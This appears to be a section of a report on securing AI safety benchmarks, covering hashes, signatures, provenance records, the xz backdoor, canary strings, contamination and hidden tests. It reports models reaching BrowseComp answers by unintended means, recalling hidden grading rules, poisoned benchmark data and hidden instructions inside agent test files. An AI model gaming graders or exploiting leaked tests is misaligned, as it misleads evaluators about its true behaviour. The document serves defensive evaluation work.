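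NeurIPS forbids reviewers in this track from using language models, partly to keep unpublished work confidential. Inspect Evals lists only public code, so that concern doesn't apply to Claude's review. Confidentiality would matter for hidden tests, because sending them to a commercial model would reveal them to a company whose models they may later evaluate. Maintainers could instead run an open model on their own computers.

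Conference review also happens only once. Reviewers had about four weeks in June 2026 for their first assessment, followed by discussions with the authors. Acceptance gives a dataset a reputation that can last for years, but it doesn't oblige anyone to correct the data when users find mistakes. A maintainer who adds a suite because it appeared at NeurIPS still has to find out who corrects its errors.

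## Proving where a test came from: signatures, fixed versions and hidden tests

Software developers have tools for checking that two people have the same copy of a file, and for recording who published it and how they made it. Most of these tools also work on test items. Finding out whether a model saw a test during training is much harder, so maintainers mostly try to keep tests out of training data by using markers or secrecy.

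### Hashes and pinned versions

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single letter of the file gives a completely different hash. No one has published a practical way to make two different files with the same hash under SHA-256, a common method. If an evaluator publishes the hashes of the test files along with a score, anyone with a copy of the files can check whether it is identical to the one the evaluator used.

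*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses evaluation results from 17 sources. When the researchers downloaded the results again on 31 July 2026, those from 15 sources matched the recorded hashes. The other two sources had gaps in their history that no hash could fill, so the researchers relied on written records for them and labelled both accordingly.

*Caleta* (2026) points out that a hash check is only as reliable as the source of the expected hash. Someone who can replace a file on a website can usually replace the hash printed beside it. Maintainers should therefore also publish the hashes somewhere they cannot edit them unnoticed.

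A hash also covers only the files that went into it, while an agent test depends on much other software. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examined 48 widely used open-source AI projects and found that together they relied on 11,508 packages. The model can change too. The paper cites a test on which GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. To repeat a result, an evaluator needs the pinned test, the exact model version and a saved copy of the software environment.

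### Signatures and public logs

A publisher creates a digital signature by signing a file's hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed that exact file, but they still have to find out whose key it is.

A simpler method gives contributors and maintainers the same secret key. *Modelstamp* (2026) shows that anyone who can check a file this way can also forge one, so the record could not settle a dispute between a contributor and a maintainer over who altered an answer. Separate public and private keys solve that problem, but an old file keeps its valid signature, so an attacker could still pass off a withdrawn test as the current one. To prevent this, maintainers also need to sign a dated list of current versions.

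With Sigstore, a free signing service, contributors don't have to look after a key for years. A contributor logs in through an existing account, such as email, and receives a certificate that links a temporary key to that account for a few minutes. Sigstore then records the signature in a transparency log, a public list designed so that nobody can remove or change an entry unnoticed. Any user can verify a file using the log, and contributors can search it for signatures that someone else has made in their name. *Sentry* (2025) adapts this kind of signing to datasets and models.

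A Sigstore signature proves only that the signer controlled the account used to sign. One person can sign with ten accounts, so signatures do not prevent a Sybil attack.

### Records of how people made a file

In-toto is a format for signed statements about the steps in making a file, such as "this person reviewed the version with this hash". SLSA is a graded set of requirements for building software. At the lowest level, a publisher records which source code and process produced a release. Higher levels require the build service to create and sign that record, which makes the record harder for the publisher to fake. For a test suite, such a record could show that the released package contains the files reviewers approved.

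Cesarano and Monperrus argue that neither in-toto nor SLSA can properly represent the ancestry of AI files, which often have several parents from different organisations. Test items can have the same problem. Someone might translate a question from one benchmark, add answer options written by a model and combine the result with a grader from another project.

In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a checkpoint that verifies these signed statements, scans the files, and then allows, quarantines or blocks the files. They have not tested it yet. Quarantine would suit an open suite, because honest volunteers will often lack the required signed statements.

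Croissant, the dataset description format that NeurIPS requires, comes from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities. It records a dataset's files, authors, licence and sources in a form that programs can read. Maintainers who find a faulty item could use these records to find other suites that declare the same source and warn their maintainers. But a program can only check what has been declared. It can confirm that the licence field contains a licence, but not that the contributor had the right to copy the questions.

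### One test from submission to a new release

Suppose a contributor submits the letterbox item, which asks how to get into a neighbour's locked letterbox unseen. The suite has 100 items, stores separate hashes for prompts and graders, and numbers its releases the way Terminal-Bench does.

| Step | What the record gains | Effect on old scores |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | The contributor's signature, both hashes and a statement that the item is original | None yet |
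| Review | A clearer prompt with a new hash, and two reviewers' signed approval of that hash | None yet |
| Release 1.0 | The maintainers' signed list of all hashes | Evaluators publish the first scores and keep every response |
| Release 1.1 | A grader that recognises refusals the old one missed; the prompts' hashes stay the same | Regrade the stored responses |
| Release 1.1.1 | The correct spelling of the contributor's name | Still valid |
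| Release 2.0 | A prompt that makes clear the neighbour has not given permission, with a new hash and new approvals | Rerun this item |

A model that scored 92 under release 1.0 because the grader missed eight refusals scores 100 under release 1.1 without being rerun. Under release 2.0, 99 of its responses still count, so the evaluator only has to run the new prompt. If the model is no longer available, the evaluator can still compare it with newer models on the 99 unchanged prompts.

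Developers already regrade stored answers in this way. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a better detector found nine more cases on BrowseComp, a web research test, in which the model had reached the answer by unintended means. Anthropic marked them wrong without rerunning the test, and the score fell from 74.72% to 74.01%.

Regrading isn't enough if the tasks change too. Anthropic corrected both the tasks and the grading in the airline section of τ²-bench, a customer-service test. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% on the original and 87.8% on the corrected version. Among older models, Sonnet 4.5 led Opus 4.1 by 70% to 63% on the original but trailed it by 77.4% to 77.9% on the corrected version. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it left out the airline results because the benchmark's maintainers had not yet adopted Anthropic's fixes. Without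 a version number or hash, readers could not tell which test an airline score came from.

MLCommons set a stricter rule for an early version of its safety benchmark. Anyone who publishes a score from a withdrawn version must label it obsolete and unfit for safety decisions (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024, *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*). Breaking the rules can lead to a permanent ban from the benchmark.

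### The xz backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools that most Linux systems include. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it largely alone for years. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same attacker, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and was publishing releases by 2023.

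In February 2024, a little over two years after the first contributions, Jia Tan published a release with a hidden backdoor. On some Linux systems, it would have let the attacker run commands through the standard remote login service. The malicious code was compressed and stored among the project's test files. A compression tool needs damaged and strange-looking files for testing, so unreadable data there did not look suspicious. A script in the release package extracted the code during the build. The crucial part of that script was missing from the public code repository, where other developers would normally look.

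Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed in March 2024 that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. Freund traced the delay to the backdoor and published a warning on 29 March, before most widely used stable versions of Linux had adopted the release.

| Check | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|
| Hash | No. The official file was the malicious one |
| Signature | No. Jia Tan had permission to sign releases |
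| Transparency log | Only afterwards, by listing what the account had signed |
| Comparing the release with the repository | Probably. It would have exposed the extra script, though the attacker could have risked putting it in the repository |
| Rebuilding the program from the release | No. The result would have contained the same backdoor |
| A second reviewer | Perhaps, if that person was truly independent |
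| A readable script that generates each test file | Probably. Reviewers could have recreated the files and compared them |
| An identity check | Perhaps. A well-funded attacker might have used someone else's documents |

A safety suite may be an even easier place to hide such material, because its test files are supposed to look suspicious. For example, a document with hidden instructions is a normal part of an agent test. Maintainers can ask contributors for the script that generates any unreadable file. They should also keep test files away from the software that builds releases.

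### Correct signatures on wrong answers

An answer key can have a valid signature and still contain wrong answers, or answers matched to the wrong questions. *Observational Indistinguishability and Integrity Blind Regions in Hybrid Quantum-Classical Workflows* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores predictions and correct labels separately. If the label file is out of date or its rows have shifted, the score can change even though the model hasn't, and the signature still passes. The paper is about systems that use quantum computers, but this part of the argument applies to any test with a separate answer key.

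Some errors don't change the current score. Suppose a model answers two requests, one labelled harmful and one harmless. If someone swaps the labels, the suite still records one failure and one pass, but a later model that refuses only the truly harmful request will fail both. A trusted copy of the original score would not expose the swap, so an auditor would need a trusted list that links each label to its request.

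Someone other than the owner of the answer key has to hold that list. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues prove that if one party controls both, a checker with no other evidence can't distinguish a consistent substitute from the original. Statistical monitoring is a weak replacement. In their experiments, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of about 5% detected only 13% of the label changes that had altered the result (343 of 2,700). A second organisation could instead store a hash of each item in the suite, which would cost very little.

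Authentication also doesn't reveal a contributor's intentions. Someone could put valid signatures on the poisoned BenchDoor data described earlier. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that integrity checks cannot rule out hidden bad behaviour in a model. But if somebody later discovers the poison, a signature makes it easier to find everything else from the same account.

### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique run of characters that maintainers put in every test file so that developers can find and remove those files from training data. BIG-bench popularised the method in 2022. Many later benchmarks included the same string so that existing filters would catch them too.

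Canary strings work only if developers cooperate. *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that they cannot stop a developer who wants to train on the tests. They also fail when someone copies a question without the string. Anthropic found that reworded questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, had stayed in Claude Opus 4.5's training data despite its efforts to remove them, as had official solutions and answers written by models. On one question, the model gave the correct answer even though its working was wrong. Anthropic now asks test writers to add canary strings to their tests, and test users to add them to model responses.

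Several models have reproduced the BIG-bench canary string. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Gemini 3 Pro did so reliably, and *reasons to care about canary strings* lists GPT-4 and several Claude models, including Opus 4.5. This proves that text with the string reached their training data, but that text may have been a blog post about testing rather than the tests themselves. Google has confirmed that it doesn't filter by canary string. It searches for the benchmark questions instead, which also catches copies without the string. Using both methods would be safer, because a developer can't search for questions from a benchmark it doesn't know about.

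*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives more direct evidence of contamination. Researchers let four public base models, which are not yet trained to be chatbots, keep writing after they had answered a test question. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to reproduce 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, including the reference solutions and a spelling mistake from the original. It also reproduced 35% of GPQA-Main, a science test whose makers had added a canary string and password-protected the files. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of GPQA-Main.

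When the researchers counted every reproduced item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first place to last. The adjusted score is too low if a model could have solved some of those items anyway, and too high if it has memorised a test but doesn't recite it. Outsiders usually can't check the training data directly. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) found that developers had published enough information to judge the overlap for only 9 of 30 models.

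Maintainers can also plant markers that reveal whether a model has trained on a test. *DyePack* (2025) uses items with unusual patterns and arbitrary answers, which a model is unlikely to give unless it has seen them. With eight patterns and ten equally likely answers for each, a model would match all eight by luck once in 100 million times. The planted answers are deliberately wrong, so maintainers must leave those items out of the score and tell reviewers about them privately.

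*AgentFairBench* (2026) puts the same canary string in its public repository and its private tests. If a model reproduces the string and its developer never had access to the repository, the maintainers conclude that the private tests have leaked. But the developer could have unknowingly picked up the string from a copy of the repository. Using a different string in each would show where the model's string came from.

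### Hidden tests

MLCommons published all 43,090 prompts in version 0.5 of its safety benchmark in April 2024, but Vidgen and colleagues expected later versions to keep some prompts secret. They worried that developers would train on the prompts, by accident or on purpose, and score well without fixing the underlying weaknesses. They also recognised that secrecy could reduce trust and prevent outsiders from learning from the tests.

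Version 1.0, called AILuminate, has 24,000 prompts. According to *AILuminate* (2025), MLCommons drew a practice set and an official set, each of 12,000 prompts, at random from the same pool. Developers can request the practice set, and anyone can download a tenth of it. MLCommons keeps the official set confidential and uses it for published grades. It can also rotate reserve prompts into the official set to look for signs that developers have tuned their models to the old ones.

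A hidden set only keeps its own questions out of training data. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, identify four other ways in which a model can get help with an answer:

- It may have trained on the documents that the test writer used.
- It may have trained on later reports of an event it is supposed to predict.
- It may have seen so many similar questions that it recognises the pattern.
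- It may find the answer during the test, for instance by searching the web.

A model could learn to recognize patterns in AILuminate's official prompts by training on its practice set. A developer who trained a model on those 12,000 practice prompts would probably improve its official grade without seeing any official prompts. Version 0.5's rules forbade training on the benchmark, but such a rule is hard to enforce when outsiders cannot inspect the training data.

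"Hidden" can also mean just that a model doesn't see the tests while it works. Terminal-Bench develops its tasks in public but doesn't give agents the grading tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that on 9 of 63 tasks, the agent Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned grading rules it had never been given. One task asked for four-part music, and when researchers prompted the model to list its instructions, it gave the exact vocal ranges in the hidden grader.

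#### Letting outsiders find errors

Keeping tests secret also makes their errors harder to find, as FrontierMath's long-undetected errors showed. Publishing a sample helps outsiders estimate how many errors there are. If AILuminate's 1,200 public prompts are a random sample and auditors find faults in 2% of them, the official set probably has a similar rate, give or take about 0.8 percentage points. That would mean roughly 240 faulty official prompts, which outsiders could not identify.

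Outside auditors who agree to keep the tests secret can look for those prompts. They should be free to publish how many errors they found and whether the maintainers fixed them. The maintainers should not be the only people who choose the auditors.

MLCommons considered publishing hidden prompts after a fixed period, such as six months, which would eventually let everyone check them. Replacing all 12,000 official prompts every six months would take 24,000 new ones a year, so a smaller suite might release only a tenth of its prompts at a time.

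Maintainers can also prove that they haven't changed a secret answer key after seeing the results. Before the evaluation, they publish a commitment, which is a hash (a code computed from the answer), and they reveal the answer later. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) plans a version of this, though its current reports are unsigned files that anyone could edit. Maintainers have to add a random secret to each answer before hashing it. Otherwise, if the only possible answers are "refuse" and "comply", a developer could hash both and see which one matches.

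#### Secret tests on a secret model

An evaluator who sends a hidden prompt to a commercial model reveals it to the developer. The developer may promise not to keep the prompt, but the evaluator has to trust that promise. Developers rarely want to give evaluators a copy of the model to run privately.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot that tried to protect both sides by using a secure enclave, a computing environment that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip signs a hash of the software it is running. Both sides check that hash, send in their encrypted material and approve the run. The enclave then runs the test and releases only the results they agreed on.

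The pilot ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on AILuminate reserve prompts that no model had processed before. AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, encrypted the prompts and judged the responses. Singapore's AI safety institute also tested the model with private prompts about harms specific to Singapore. The paper describes the method but gives no safety scores.

Google owned the model, provided the cloud computers and ran the service that verified the enclave. Some of Google's code was proprietary, and AVERI accepted that it could not inspect everything. The pilot therefore probably protects better against an accidental leak than against Google deliberately reading the prompts. A stronger test would use a cloud provider and verifier independent of the model's developer. Legal agreements and code reviews took more effort than the computing, which could make the method impractical for a small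 suite run by volunteers.

### Conflicts of interest and identity

*Double Blind Evals* lists a Google affiliation for half of its 30 authors, so readers can take that into account. Contributors to a test suite should likewise declare, for each item, who employs them, who paid for the work, and which models they tried the item on before submitting it. FrontierMath's undisclosed funding shows why the suite's maintainers should also disclose who funds it and who can see its hidden tests.

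Maintainers can use these declarations to check a ranking. Suppose employees of the company behind model B wrote 100 of a suite's 1,000 items. B passes 95 of those items and A passes 70. Of the other 900, A passes 810 and B passes 790. B leads by 885 to 880 overall, but A leads by 20 without the company's items. That doesn't prove bias, because the employees may have found a weakness that outsiders missed. Maintainers could publish both results so readers can see that the order depends on one company's contributions.

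People can lie in a declaration, so maintainers may also want to check who contributors are. These checks can endanger some contributors, such as an employee whose test reveals a fault in the employer's model, or someone who writes prompts about a government that jails its critics. Sigstore could increase the danger, because its public log can permanently link a person's email address to a test.

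A trusted intermediary, such as a university or a press-freedom group, could privately check a contributor's identity and conflicts of interest, then sign the item under a pseudonym. If the contributor's pseudonym stayed the same, maintainers could trace their other items if one item turned out to be hostile. The intermediary would have to keep its records safe and make sure nobody got two pseudonyms.

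Some people will not trust any intermediary with their name. Maintainers could still accept their tests after a reviewer rewrites the prompt and independently reproduces the result. They could also limit how many fully anonymous tests count towards the official score, so that one person with many accounts could not decide a close ranking.
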